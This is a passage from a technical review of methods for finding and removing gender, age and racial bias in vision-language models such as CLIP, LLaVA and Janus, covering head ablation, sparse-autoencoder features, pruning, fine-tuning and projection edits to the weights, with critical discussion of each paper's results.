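The control still compares the best result of a long search with the average of ten random draws. A drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation of those draws, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. But because one head accounts for most of the effect, a wide enough search might have found that head even if the text comparison were uninformative. Choosing the thresholds on half of the photographs and measuring V on the other half would be a stronger test.

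### Age bias barely moved

The same procedure picked three heads for age. Switching them off changed V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, while switching off random heads gave 0.226. The largest age gap was among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of the young ones and 44.8% of the older ones. With the three heads off, it still recognised 44.8% of the older guards, and V for this class rose from 0.238 to 0.247. There were only 29 older guards, so this class alone is weak evidence.

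Yasser and colleagues suggest that age bias may be spread across many parts of the model, or that their text comparison may be poor at finding age. A better search would solve only the second problem. Their ablations also cover only the last four layers, because the direct contribution of earlier heads hardly varies between pictures. They would therefore miss an earlier head that passes age information to later layers.

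### Correcting heads as well as switching them off

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, use a different search and add a repair step. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, looks for heads that behave differently when CLIP is right and when it is wrong. It uses pictures that contradict a stereotype, such as a female pilot, and pairs each occupation with a rival that employs mostly the other gender, such as flight attendant. Each head gets a score for each picture:

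score = (head's contribution · text vector for "pilot") − (head's contribution · text vector for "flight attendant")

The method credits only the top-scoring head for each picture. It then compares each head's share of the credit on pictures the model classified wrongly with its share on pictures the model classified correctly. A head counts as spurious if its share is clearly larger on the wrongly classified pictures, and as useful if its share is clearly larger on the correctly classified ones.

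Locate-Then-Correct replaces the output of spurious heads with their mean. (The researchers found no difference between mean and zero ablation.) For the useful heads, it strengthens features that distinguish the two occupations. GPT-4o lists visual differences between them, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction u of length 1. The method then changes the head's output z to

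z + (z · u)u

This doubles the component of z along u, for example from 0.3 to 0.6. Both steps change activations while the model runs, but not its stored weights.

Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on GenderBias-VL, a set of synthetic pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They used 25 occupations to choose the heads and the other 152 to test the result, so their test is less circular than the FACET search. The table shows the average gap in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for CLIP ViT-L/14.

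| Change to the model | Ten most biased occupations | All test occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 12.9 |
| Spurious heads ablated | 43.7 | 10.7 |
| Useful heads strengthened | 24.8 | 10.3 |
| Both | 18.0 | 9.8 |
| Both, but on random heads | 35.3 | 14.6 |

In all three model sizes, strengthening the useful heads did more than switching off the spurious ones, so most of Locate-Then-Correct's success comes from helping the model recognise occupations.

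On the ten most biased occupations, applying both steps to random heads as a control reduced the gap more than ablating the correctly identified heads did. But across all occupations, the random version increased the gap from 12.9 to 14.6. A likely reason is that the researchers picked the ten occupations because the original model had its largest gaps there. With only about 34 test pictures per occupation, some of those gaps were probably large by chance, and almost any change that reshuffles the predictions would shrink them. The figures for all occupations are more trustworthy, and on those, ablating the identified heads reduced the gap modestly, from 12.9 to 9.8.

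Ablating the spurious heads also reduced bias somewhat on real photographs. The researchers searched the FairFace portraits for "evil", "smart" and similar words, and used ablation alone because these searches have no correct answer. MaxSkew (times 100) fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in CLIP ViT-B/16, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14.

CLIP tends to mistake a waterbird for a landbird when the background is land. Yeo and colleagues found heads that linked the background to the type of bird. Switching these off damaged the recognition of backgrounds much less than switching off the heads that represent the background itself. They found no such separation for gender. The heads that linked gender to occupation were the same ones that represented gender. Switching off whole heads may therefore be too coarse a way to remove a gender stereotype without also damaging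 the recognition of gender.

### Splitting activations into finer features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an added network that divides a model's activations more finely. It rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The extra network in DeBiasLens, An and colleagues' method, is an SAE. DeBiasLens leaves the model's weights unchanged, which makes it a useful comparison for weight edits.

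They attach an SAE to the last layer of CLIP's image or text encoder. The list has eight times as many entries as the original vector, and only 20 can be active at once. If v is the original vector, z the list of features and v̂ₘ a reconstruction that uses only m of them, training mainly minimises

Σₘ ‖v − v̂ₘ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The sum rewards accurate reconstruction at several levels of detail, and the last term penalises activity in the list. For the image encoder, the training data were 86,744 faces from FairFace. Training doesn't require labels for gender, age or race, but the next step does.

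An and colleagues call the features they look for "social neurons", although these belong to the SAE and not to CLIP. A feature qualifies for a group if it is active in at least 90% of that group's pictures and in fewer than 90% of any other group's pictures. The method chooses the qualifying feature with the highest average activation in the group. A feature active in 91% of the pictures of women and 89% of the pictures of men would qualify for women, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a feature distinguishes the groups well.

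When the model runs, DeBiasLens sets the chosen features to zero, rebuilds the vector as v̂ and mixes it with the original:

v′ = αv̂ + (1 − α)v

At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the rebuilt vector replaces the original entirely. The researchers generally use 0.6.

On the text side of CLIP ViT-B/16, this reduced MaxSkew (times 100) from 33.5 to 16.2 for searches that name an occupation. In a single search, that would mean the overrepresented gender's share of the results fell from about 70% to 59%. Two earlier methods that alter text embeddings did better on the same searches, scoring 14.5 and 10.2. The image-side version reached 21.5, though in a larger CLIP model the image side did better than the text side.

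The results depend heavily on α. On the image side, full strength (α = 1) cut accuracy on ImageNette to 59.1%, probably because the SAE learned to reconstruct faces and so does a poor job with a church or a chainsaw, whichever features are set to zero. On the text side, MaxSkew falls from 16.7 to 7.1 as α rises to 0.6, then climbs to 13.2 at α = 1, so full strength reduces bias less than α = 0.6 does.

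### Did the chosen features matter?

If rebuilding the vector can damage accuracy by itself, it might also reduce bias by itself. An and colleagues checked this by switching off random features instead of the chosen ones. The table gives MaxSkew (times 100) for the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16 at α = 1.

| Bias measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
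|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

The chosen features clearly matter for age and race. Switching off the age features lowers age bias to 72.7, compared with 90.1 when random features are switched off, and the race features have a similar effect on racial bias. For gender, the chosen features are barely better than random ones, including at α = 0.6, where random features give 14.1 and gender features 13.9. The unmodified model scored 18.8 in a nearly identical test, so almost all of the improvement in gender bias seems to come from passing the vector through the SAE.

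An and colleagues report that gender features are more specific in the text encoder, where switching them off reduces gender bias and has almost no effect on age bias, so the doubt about gender applies mainly to the image encoder. Their age result for the image encoder contrasts with that of Yasser and colleagues, who could hardly affect age bias by switching off heads. The two groups used different CLIP models and measures, but the contrast suggests that a bias can be hard to find in whole heads and still show up in finer features.

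The results for InternVL2-8B raise the same doubt. An and colleagues attached an SAE to its image encoder and asked ambiguous questions about gender and age. At α = 1, accuracy was 87.87% on gender questions and 48.51% on age questions, whether they switched off the gender features or the age features. They suggest that in larger models, intervening on one attribute also affects others. But we would also expect identical results if the choice of features made no difference.

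DeBiasLens chooses features by when they are active, which may be a weakness because a feature can be active without affecting the output. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compares this kind of selection with attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the answer. The two approaches affected bias differently, and their effects varied between demographic attributes.

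*debiaSAE* (Sasse, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead picked 12 features from ready-made SAEs because their descriptions mentioned fairness, gender equity or similar ideas, then strengthened or weakened them in the generative model PaliGemma 2. On VisoGender's pictures of one person, the best setting reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 0.75 to 0.60. But when the question misstated the person's gender, changing the same feature turned a gap of 0.85 into one of 0.36 in favour of the other gender, so a description that mentions fairness evidently doesn't guarantee that a feature makes the model fairer.

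### Does finding a sensitive part show where to edit?

Someone editing a model's weights needs to know how its output will respond to a lasting change in them, but an ablation or similar test measures the response to only one kind of interference. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two responses directly in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Researchers asked a vision-language model pairs of questions about FACET photographs, such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" and the same question with "male". While the model processed the question with the wrong gender, they blended in one layer's activations from the question with the right gender, at a strength of 40%. They measured the layer's sensitivity by how much this changed the model's preference for "yes". By this measure, the language model's layers were more sensitive than the image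 encoder's, and the last language layer was the most sensitive.

Zhao and colleagues then edited six layers, one at a time, multiplying some of the MLP weights by 0.7 and measuring the change in a bias score. Language layer 16 was the second most sensitive of the six, but editing it changed the score by only 0.003. Editing the last language layer changed it by 0.182, and editing the first image layer changed it by 0.183, although that layer had been only about half as sensitive. They reported a correlation of 0.33 between sensitivity and the effect of the edit.

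This experiment has serious weaknesses. Six layers are too few to estimate a correlation, and recalculating it from the paper's rounded values gives a result even closer to zero. The researchers describe the changes as reductions in bias, but by their formula a positive change would mean the score went up. They also warn that weakening the image encoder may just make the model answer "no" by default, which could look like less bias. For the last image layer, the change was 0.161 however strongly they scaled the weights, and they suspect the edit never reached the model's output. If so, the original and edited models may not have been measured in the same way. The layer 16 result is still a useful warning that a layer can be sensitive to replaced activations but hardly respond to a change in its weights. Pruning methods that rank weights by gradients also need to be checked against the effect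 of actually changing those weights.

The location can also depend on the question and the pictures. In InstructBLIP-7B, another generative VLM, the language layers were the most sensitive when the question named an occupation, and the image layers had almost no effect. When Zhao and colleagues left the occupation out, the image layers dominated. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on photographs from FACET but only 28% on those from MS COCO. Someone who chose a layer to edit based on one such test could miss the layers that matter in another.

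Removing a gender association can make the output more skewed. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four generative VLMs, including LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5-8B, on pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible. When the models had to guess, they labelled 88 to 97% of the hairdressers male. The researchers also compared the models' internal image vectors with lists of male and female words. For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the vectors were closer to the female words in the middle layers, but this difference largely disappeared before the output.

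The models' middle layers link hairdressers with women, yet the models guess "female" too rarely. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from those layers, the models guessed "female" even less often. Adding a female direction changed a "male" answer to "female", while adding a random vector did not. The association in the middle layers therefore affects the answer, but it works against the male default, so removing it as a stereotype can strengthen that default. The researchers haven't yet found which components suppress the association in the later layers.

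The evidence for L23H4 in CLIP ViT-L/14 is stronger than most, because switching off this head sharply reduced a specific error, while switching off random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect on overall bias. The head is therefore a reasonable place to try an edit, but the stereotype isn't necessarily stored there. The head works with information from earlier layers, and much of the gap between male and female doctors remains without it. It also seems to help the model recognise nurses. A useful weight edit would have to remove the part of the head's output that links gender to occupation and keep the rest, and switching off the whole head can't show whether that is possible.

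## How do pruning and fine-tuning compare?

Pruning makes an ablation permanent by deleting parts of the model, while fine-tuning keeps every part and adjusts the weights through further training. Girrbach and colleagues tried both on five of their 22 generative VLMs: InternVL2-8B, MobileVLM-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, and two versions of LLaVA-1.6, built on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They changed only the language model, not the image encoder. Because they used the same models and tests for every method, their results are easier to compare than scores from separate papers.

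### The training target

The researchers asked questions such as "Can this person work independently?" and offered the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure", labelled A to C in shuffled order. Their methods try to reduce this loss:

L = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, "no" 0.1 and "unsure" 0.2, the loss is |0.7 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.6. The researchers set the target for "yes" and "no" at one half each because a model could otherwise lower both probabilities by no longer answering in the requested format. They didn't train towards "unsure" because the models often gave it little probability to begin with.

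The loss includes no comparison between men and women, and it penalizes "unsure" as an answer. When neither "yes" nor "no" has a probability above one half, the loss is 1 − p(yes) − p(no), the total probability of all other answers. A model that is certain of "unsure" therefore has a loss of 1, the same as a model that is certain of "yes".

Full fine-tuning uses this loss to adjust all the weights in the language model's transformer layers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only the add-on BA:

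W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 128 that the researchers chose, B and A together hold about one million. Training B and A instead of the full matrix saves memory and limits how training can change the model. Prompt tuning changes no weights. It learns 20 vectors that go before the picture and the question in the model's input. For comparison, the researchers also tried prompt engineering, which adds an instruction not to judge people by gender, race or other physical characteristics.

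They trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half, which included 20 occupations. The test also used different photographs and wordings. For example, one training question asked whether the person would be "better suited to be" a member of one occupation, while a test question asked whether another occupation would be "a better fit". A method therefore couldn't succeed by memorising particular questions, although the three answer options stayed the same.

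### How the pruning score works

To decide what to delete, the researchers estimated how important each weight w is for a given loss:

I(w) = |∂L/∂w × w|

The gradient ∂L/∂w shows how fast the loss L changes as the weight w changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. For a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4, the estimate is 0.2.

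They calculated this importance once for the bias loss and once for MME, a general set of questions about pictures, where the loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. They then subtracted one from the other:

score = importance for MME − importance for bias

A weight with an importance of 0.05 for MME and 0.20 for bias has a score of −0.15, so it is an early candidate for removal. If its importance for MME were 0.30, its score would be +0.10 and it would be less likely to be removed. The method uses these scores to remove whole attention heads and MLP neurons, starting with the lowest-scoring ones.

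The estimate is most reliable for a small change to a single weight, but the researchers deleted at least a tenth of the heads and neurons at once. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect, so a weight whose deletion would make the answers more lopsided can get the same bias importance as one whose deletion would even them out. Because the bias loss does not account for gender, a weight can also score highly just by affecting "yes" and "no" answers in general. The model may need many such weights to answer ordinary questions.

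### Results for the five models

The bias columns show the average share of test items for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women. The other columns show the relative change in score on three general question sets.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | Seed-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Prompt engineering | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −11% | −3% | −4% |
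| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −10% | −14% | −5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | −24% | −17% | −14% |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning 10% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Pruning 20% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −44% | −28% | −28% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.35 | −54% | −42% | −41% |
| Pruning 40% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | −69% | −48% | −50% |
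| Pruning 50% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | −92% | −51% | −73% |

Full fine-tuning did better than 10% pruning on all three bias measures. It also lowered scores less on MMBench and Seed-Bench-2, and about as much on MME. LoRA left slightly more occupation bias than 10% pruning (0.38 versus 0.33), a difference of only one occupation per model, but its drop in MMBench score was less than a third as large. Girrbach and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA for cautious debiasing and full fine-tuning for a stronger effect.

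Prompt tuning produced the lowest bias scores, but the average MMBench score fell from 0.60 to 0.24. The plain instruction worked almost as well as LoRA on occupations, with a score of 0.41 compared with LoRA's 0.38. It had much less effect on personality traits.

The researchers also tested the models on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. The score rose by 23% after full fine-tuning and fell by 32% after 10% pruning. But the original models scored only 0.26, which is close to guessing, so the increase is weak evidence that fine-tuning made them more capable.

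Pruning more of the model didn't steadily reduce the bias. Pruning 20% left more bias than pruning 10% in all three categories, and pruning 50% left more trait and occupation bias than pruning 40%. With half of its heads and neurons gone, the average model scored only 0.05 on MMBench, yet 31% of the occupations still showed a significant gender difference. An and colleagues think pruning probably does this damage because neurons serve several purposes.

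The averages don't show how much the results varied between models. In InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five, fine-tuning halved the trait bias and almost eliminated the skill and occupation bias. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased, fine-tuning increased the bias, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did. The researchers suggest that the training may be too aggressive for a model that starts with little bias.

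### Less bias or less informative answers?

A model that gives everyone the same answer shows no gender difference, and training on the half-and-half target may produce such a model. It might give "yes" the same probability whether the question is about leadership, arrogance or carpentry.

Girrbach and colleagues saw signs of this in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B's answers to four prompts about two photographs. After prompt tuning or either kind of fine-tuning, the model was no longer confident in any of the three options and gave them similar probabilities. The loss should have pushed the probability of "unsure" towards zero, but that probability apparently rose. The researchers think this happened because they shuffled the options. "Yes" could be A, B or C, so the model may have learned to spread its probability across the letters regardless of what they stood for. Giving each option a probability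 of one third produces a loss of 0.33, which is lower than the loss for a confident answer but still far from the target.

A near-tie between "yes", "no" and "unsure" is a poor way to express reasonable uncertainty about whether a stranger can lead a team. If the software always picks the most probable option, a tiny difference in probability determines the answer, and the answer could still be different for a man and a woman.

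Flattened letter probabilities could also damage answers to questions that the picture does settle. They may account for part of the drop in MMBench score after fine-tuning, since MMBench is also a multiple-choice test. A simple check would be to ask the edited models whether the person is wearing a hat, with the same three options. A model that had only become more careful would still give one option a high probability.

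Flattening might also help explain the result for LLaVA-1.5-13B. If training makes all the answers more alike, the variation within each group shrinks, so a smaller gap between men and women can become statistically significant. The count of biased items could then rise even though the gaps had become smaller.

### Neurons that amplify bias and neurons that restrain it

Pruning can be much more selective than deleting a tenth of a language model's heads and neurons. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) removed between one and 40 neurons from three text-only models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B. They searched for them with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed" and the same text with "woman" in place of "man". Both prompts must split into the same number of tokens,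 the word pieces that a model reads. The English set has 70 pairs covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion.

For each MLP neuron, they recorded its activation, averaged it over each prompt and calculated

BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation for prompt 1 − mean activation for prompt 2|

They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. The method needs no training and runs on consumer hardware.

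The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to the changed word, but not how it affects the model's output. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 0.9 for "woman" and 0.3 for "man", so both score 0.6 and rank equally. One adds a vector that makes a stereotyped continuation more likely, and the other adds one that makes it less likely. Deleting the first reduces the bias, deleting the second increases it, and deleting both may change little.

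The results fit this explanation. Deleting the selected neurons changed how the models responded to demographic attributes, sometimes reducing bias and sometimes increasing it. The direction could also reverse as Martra and colleagues deleted more neurons. They contrast this with earlier work on BERT, an older text model, in which other researchers selected the neurons that most pushed the model towards stereotyped answers. Deleting those neurons consistently made the model less confident in such answers.

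*Fairness Pruning* proposes, as a next step, a signed score that separates neurons that amplify bias from those that restrain it. The sign of the activation difference won't be enough, because both neurons in the example respond more to "woman". The score must also account for how each neuron's output affects the answer. The same problem could contribute to the erratic pruning results of Girrbach and colleagues, whose importance score also discards the sign.

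Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.49% of its performance on reasoning and general knowledge tests with up to 40 neurons deleted. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits, but this is weak evidence for that. Forty neurons are only about 0.03% of the model's MLP neurons, and deleting 40 others at random would probably also do little harm.

Other work on text-only models suggests that pruning can reduce bias. In *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, Zayed et al. (2024) removed attention heads that made models less fair and kept those that mattered most for language. The reduction in gender bias ranged from 8% in Llama 2 to 39.5% in a version of GPT-Neo, with only a slight drop in performance. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) found that removing individual neurons reduced racial bias more effectively than removing heads.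 Average bias came close to zero in the setting used to choose the neurons, but it fell by only about 40% when they chose neurons using financial decisions and tested the model on commercial transactions.

### Fine-tuning towards correct answers

Cheng and colleagues fine-tune models to give the correct label for a picture, such as the person's occupation, rather than pushing them equally towards "yes" and "no". They multiply the usual training loss for each picture by e^(−skew), which equals the true share of the person's group divided by its predicted share. This gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the model's predictions.

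Suppose half of the nurses in the training pictures are women, but 80% of the people the model labels as nurses are women. A picture of a female nurse gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a picture of a male nurse gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, four times as much. The method also drops some pictures from overrepresented groups and repeats some from overlooked ones. If a picture involves several attributes, such as gender, race and age, the method uses the one with the largest skew.

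The researchers trained LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Bunny on synthetic pictures of people in various occupations. They measured how badly a model overlooks people by averaging the lowest skew for each occupation, where 0 is ideal. On new pictures from the same collection, LLaVA-7B's average rose from −2.06 to −0.17, which means the most overlooked group went from about 13% of its proper share to 84%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same balanced collection, without the extra weighting, reached 76%.

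The improvement carried over only partly to their own test set of concepts such as "good student". There, the most underrepresented group rose from about 20% to 22% of its proper share, while the most overrepresented group fell from 4.4 to 2.1 times its proper share.

General performance hardly changed. LLaVA-7B's MMBench score went from 64.7 to 64.2, and no model lost much more than half a point on any of the three general tests. This depended on a low learning rate (the size of each training step). When the researchers made Bunny's learning rate 50 times larger, its bias fell further, but its accuracy on questions about text in pictures dropped from 65.2% to 41.1%. They chose the lower rate after seeing this trade-off.

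A model can't meet this training target by giving the same vague answer to everyone, because it still has to recognise the occupation. This is an advantage over the half-and-half loss. But the bias scores measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which method removes more bias.

### Fine-tuning for equal performance

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a medical version of LLaVA that writes reports on chest X-rays. These reports rarely mention gender or race, so the harm is that they are less accurate for some groups than for others. The researchers suspect that the model uses demographic clues in the images as shortcuts.

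Their method adds a small classifier that tries to predict a patient's age group, gender and race from the language model's activations. Training alternates between improving this classifier and changing the LoRA weights to make its job harder. For the second step, the penalty is

average log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − average log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ)

Here φ is the probability that the classifier gives to patient i's true group aᵢ, based on either that patient's activations hᵢ or another patient's activations hⱼ. If the classifier gives the true group a probability of 0.9 from the patient's own activations and 0.5 from other patients', the penalty is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.59. If both probabilities are 0.5, the penalty is 0. The ordinary training loss still applies throughout, so the model is also trained to keep writing accurate reports.

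The table compares FairLLaVA with LLaVA-Rad, an existing medical model, on a large hospital dataset. Each gap is the difference in score between the groups with the best and worst reports. RadGraph-F1 checks whether a report contains the right findings and relations between them, and GREEN uses a language model to assess clinically significant errors. Higher overall scores are better on both metrics.

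| Measure | Model | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1 | LLaVA-Rad | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 | 29.8 |
| RadGraph-F1 | FairLLaVA | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| GREEN | LLaVA-Rad | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GREEN | FairLLaVA | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 34.3 |

Five of the six gaps narrowed, but the race gap on GREEN widened, and overall quality fell slightly. On a second X-ray dataset, the age gap on GREEN narrowed only from 31.5 to 30.5.

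Bhosale and colleagues also found small gaps in weak models. Qwen2.5-7B had a race gap of only 1.9 on GREEN, but its overall score was 16.1, less than half FairLLaVA's. They therefore divided each overall score by 1 plus the gap. This combined score depends heavily on the units. For age on RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA scores about three times as high as LLaVA-Rad when the figures are percentages, but only about 9% higher when they are fractions between 0 and 1. The separate gaps and overall scores are easier to interpret.

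Both Cheng and colleagues and Bhosale and colleagues show that fine-tuning can reduce some group differences with little loss of general performance, which strengthens the case for it. But neither group tested pruning, so the ranking of the two methods still rests mainly on the five models that Girrbach and colleagues studied. Their lightest pruning removed 10% of the heads and neurons, more than 300 times the largest cut in *Fairness Pruning*. A much lighter cut, guided by a score that keeps the sign, might do better in a VLM.

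## Can a bias direction be projected out of the weights?

Switching off head L23H4 in CLIP reduced a gender error, but it also removed whatever the head contributed to recognising nurses. Projection is more selective because it deletes only the part of a component's output that lies along chosen directions. For example, *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) describes a method that removes four directions from the output of each chosen head in a language model, instead of setting the whole output to zero.

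The approach assumes that some set of directions fully contains the gender bias in a model's vectors. Researchers first made this assumption about word vectors in 2016, and *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) calls it the linear bias subspace hypothesis. If the bias also takes other forms, a projection can remove only part of it.

### From a projection to a weight edit

Let P be a matrix whose columns span the bias subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. (This isn't the matrix P that maps CLIP's internal vectors into its shared space.) For any vector v, Pᵀv gives the extent of v along each bias direction, and PPᵀv is the part of v that lies inside the subspace. Subtracting that part gives

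v − PPᵀv = (I − PPᵀ)v

For a component that writes v = Wx to the residual stream, this is

(I − PPᵀ)(Wx) = ((I − PPᵀ)W)x

As with a single direction, an editor can therefore store the projected matrix in place of W:

W := (I − PPᵀ)W

After this edit, Wx has no part along the bias directions, whatever the picture or question. If the component also adds a constant vector, the editor must project the bias directions out of that vector too. Multiplying on the other side, to get W(I − PPᵀ), removes the bias directions from the component's input, but its output can still have a part along them.

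*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) already used projections stored in the weights of selected MLP layers to reduce gender bias in a text-only language model.

### When the edit equals removal at run time

Projecting a bias direction out of one component's weights has the same effect as projecting it out of that component's output at run time. But the residual stream is a running sum, so a weight edit matches a run-time projection of the stream at every layer only if the editor applies the same projection to everything that adds to the stream. In a generative VLM, these sources include the word embeddings, the connecting layer that supplies the image features, and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer.

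Any source left unedited will still contribute to the bias. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 1.0 along a bias direction, with 0.5 coming from the starting vector, 0.3 from attention and 0.2 from the MLPs. Editing only the attention and MLP matrices leaves 0.5 for later layers to read. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives a similar toy example, in which switching off the neurons identified as biased only halves the bias component. Halving the component won't necessarily halve the bias in the answer, because later layers may amplify what remains.

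Removing a different subspace from each layer can also leave bias behind. If the editor removes direction p from layer 9 and direction q from layer 10, layer 9 can still write along q, and the edit to layer 10 doesn't delete what is already in the residual stream.

Even after an edit with no leaks, a later MLP can recombine any information about gender and occupation that remains in the residual stream and express the stereotype along a direction outside P.

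### OmniDebias in two dimensions

Lin, Yuan and colleagues developed OmniDebias, the most ambitious edit of this kind, to remove stereotypes from Janus and BAGEL while keeping the models' knowledge of gender, race and age.

Suppose the difference between the activations for a man and a woman is (4, 1) for "CEO" and (4, −1) for "nurse". The average, (4, 0), counts as knowledge of gender, and OmniDebias keeps it. The deviations from the average, (0, 1) and (0, −1), count as bias. Both lie on the second axis, so P has one column, (0, 1), and I − PPᵀ is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Multiplying W by this matrix sets its second row to zero:

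W with rows (4, 4) and (1, −1) becomes W with rows (4, 4) and (0, 0)

If the component's inputs for male and female CEOs differ by (1, 0), and those for male and female nurses differ by (0, 1), the original W turns these differences into (4, 1) and (4, −1). The edited W turns both into (4, 0). The model can still distinguish men from women, but the difference no longer depends on the occupation.

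Real models may not cleanly separate stereotypes from factual gender. In experiments on text-only models, *GKnow* (2026) found that switching off neurons tied only to stereotypes wasn't enough to change the models' final predictions, possibly because stereotyped answers also depend on neurons that carry factual gender.

OmniDebias also uses a different subspace in each layer, so it has the leak described above. Lin, Yuan and colleagues say the edit removes bias from the residual stream, but their formula only restricts what each edited matrix adds to it. They say they project the "output transformations" but don't list the matrices, so it is unclear whether the starting vectors leak as well.

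### Protecting the meaning of an occupation

Setting the second row to zero removes everything the component writes along that axis. If the same axis also helped the model distinguish CEOs from nurses, the edit would damage that ability.

OmniDebias tries to prevent this by first finding the directions that carry occupation. For each occupation, it averages the activations over all demographic groups, then subtracts the average over all occupations. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks directions by how much the resulting vectors vary along them, and OmniDebias removes the top five from the deviations in Janus. If a deviation is (0, 1, 1) and occupation lies along (0, 0, 1), this leaves (0, 1, 0), so the edit no longer affects the third axis. OmniDebias then applies SVD to the filtered deviations and keeps the three strongest directions.

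This filter can also preserve a stereotype. When a model mistakes a female doctor for a nurse, its activations may have shifted along the same direction that separates doctors from nurses. The filter treats that direction as ordinary content, so the edit doesn't correct the shift. Lin, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that filtering too many directions can remove real bias from the estimate, and they chose five as the best balance. But their training sentences cover only 14 occupations, which can differ along at most 13 directions, so five is a large share of the possible directions.

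### Merging biases across attributes and tasks

The method now has separate bias directions for gender, race and age in each of three tasks: generating text from text, generating images from text and describing images. It merges them in two steps, first across attributes within each task and then across tasks. Each step stacks the directions and uses SVD to keep the strongest three in Janus and the strongest four in BAGEL.

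Directions shared by several attributes rank highest. Suppose the biases for gender and race both lie along (1, 0, 0), while the bias for age lies along (0, 1, 0). In the stacked matrix, the shared direction has a strength of √2 and the age direction a strength of 1. If the method kept only one direction, it would drop the age direction.

The merge therefore relies on stereotypes about different groups being similar inside the model. If they are, the edit may also reduce biases that nobody listed, but otherwise it will miss stereotypes specific to one group. The merge also doesn't account for how strong each bias was, because every direction has length 1 when merged.

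### Results in Janus and BAGEL

The table shows the results for Janus-Pro-7B and BAGEL-7B. The image-to-text score is MeanAbsSkew on 18 concepts such as "good student". The text-to-image score is the parity score, where 1 is an even mix. The text-to-text score is the counterfactual distance between descriptions of different groups.

| Task | Attribute | Janus, original | Janus, edited | Janus, fine-tuned | BAGEL, original | BAGEL, edited |
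|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images to text (lower is better) | Gender | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| | Race | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| | Age | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Text to images (higher is better) | Gender | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| | Race | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| | Age | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Text to text (lower is better) | Gender | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
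| | Race | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| | Age | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Socioeconomic status | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

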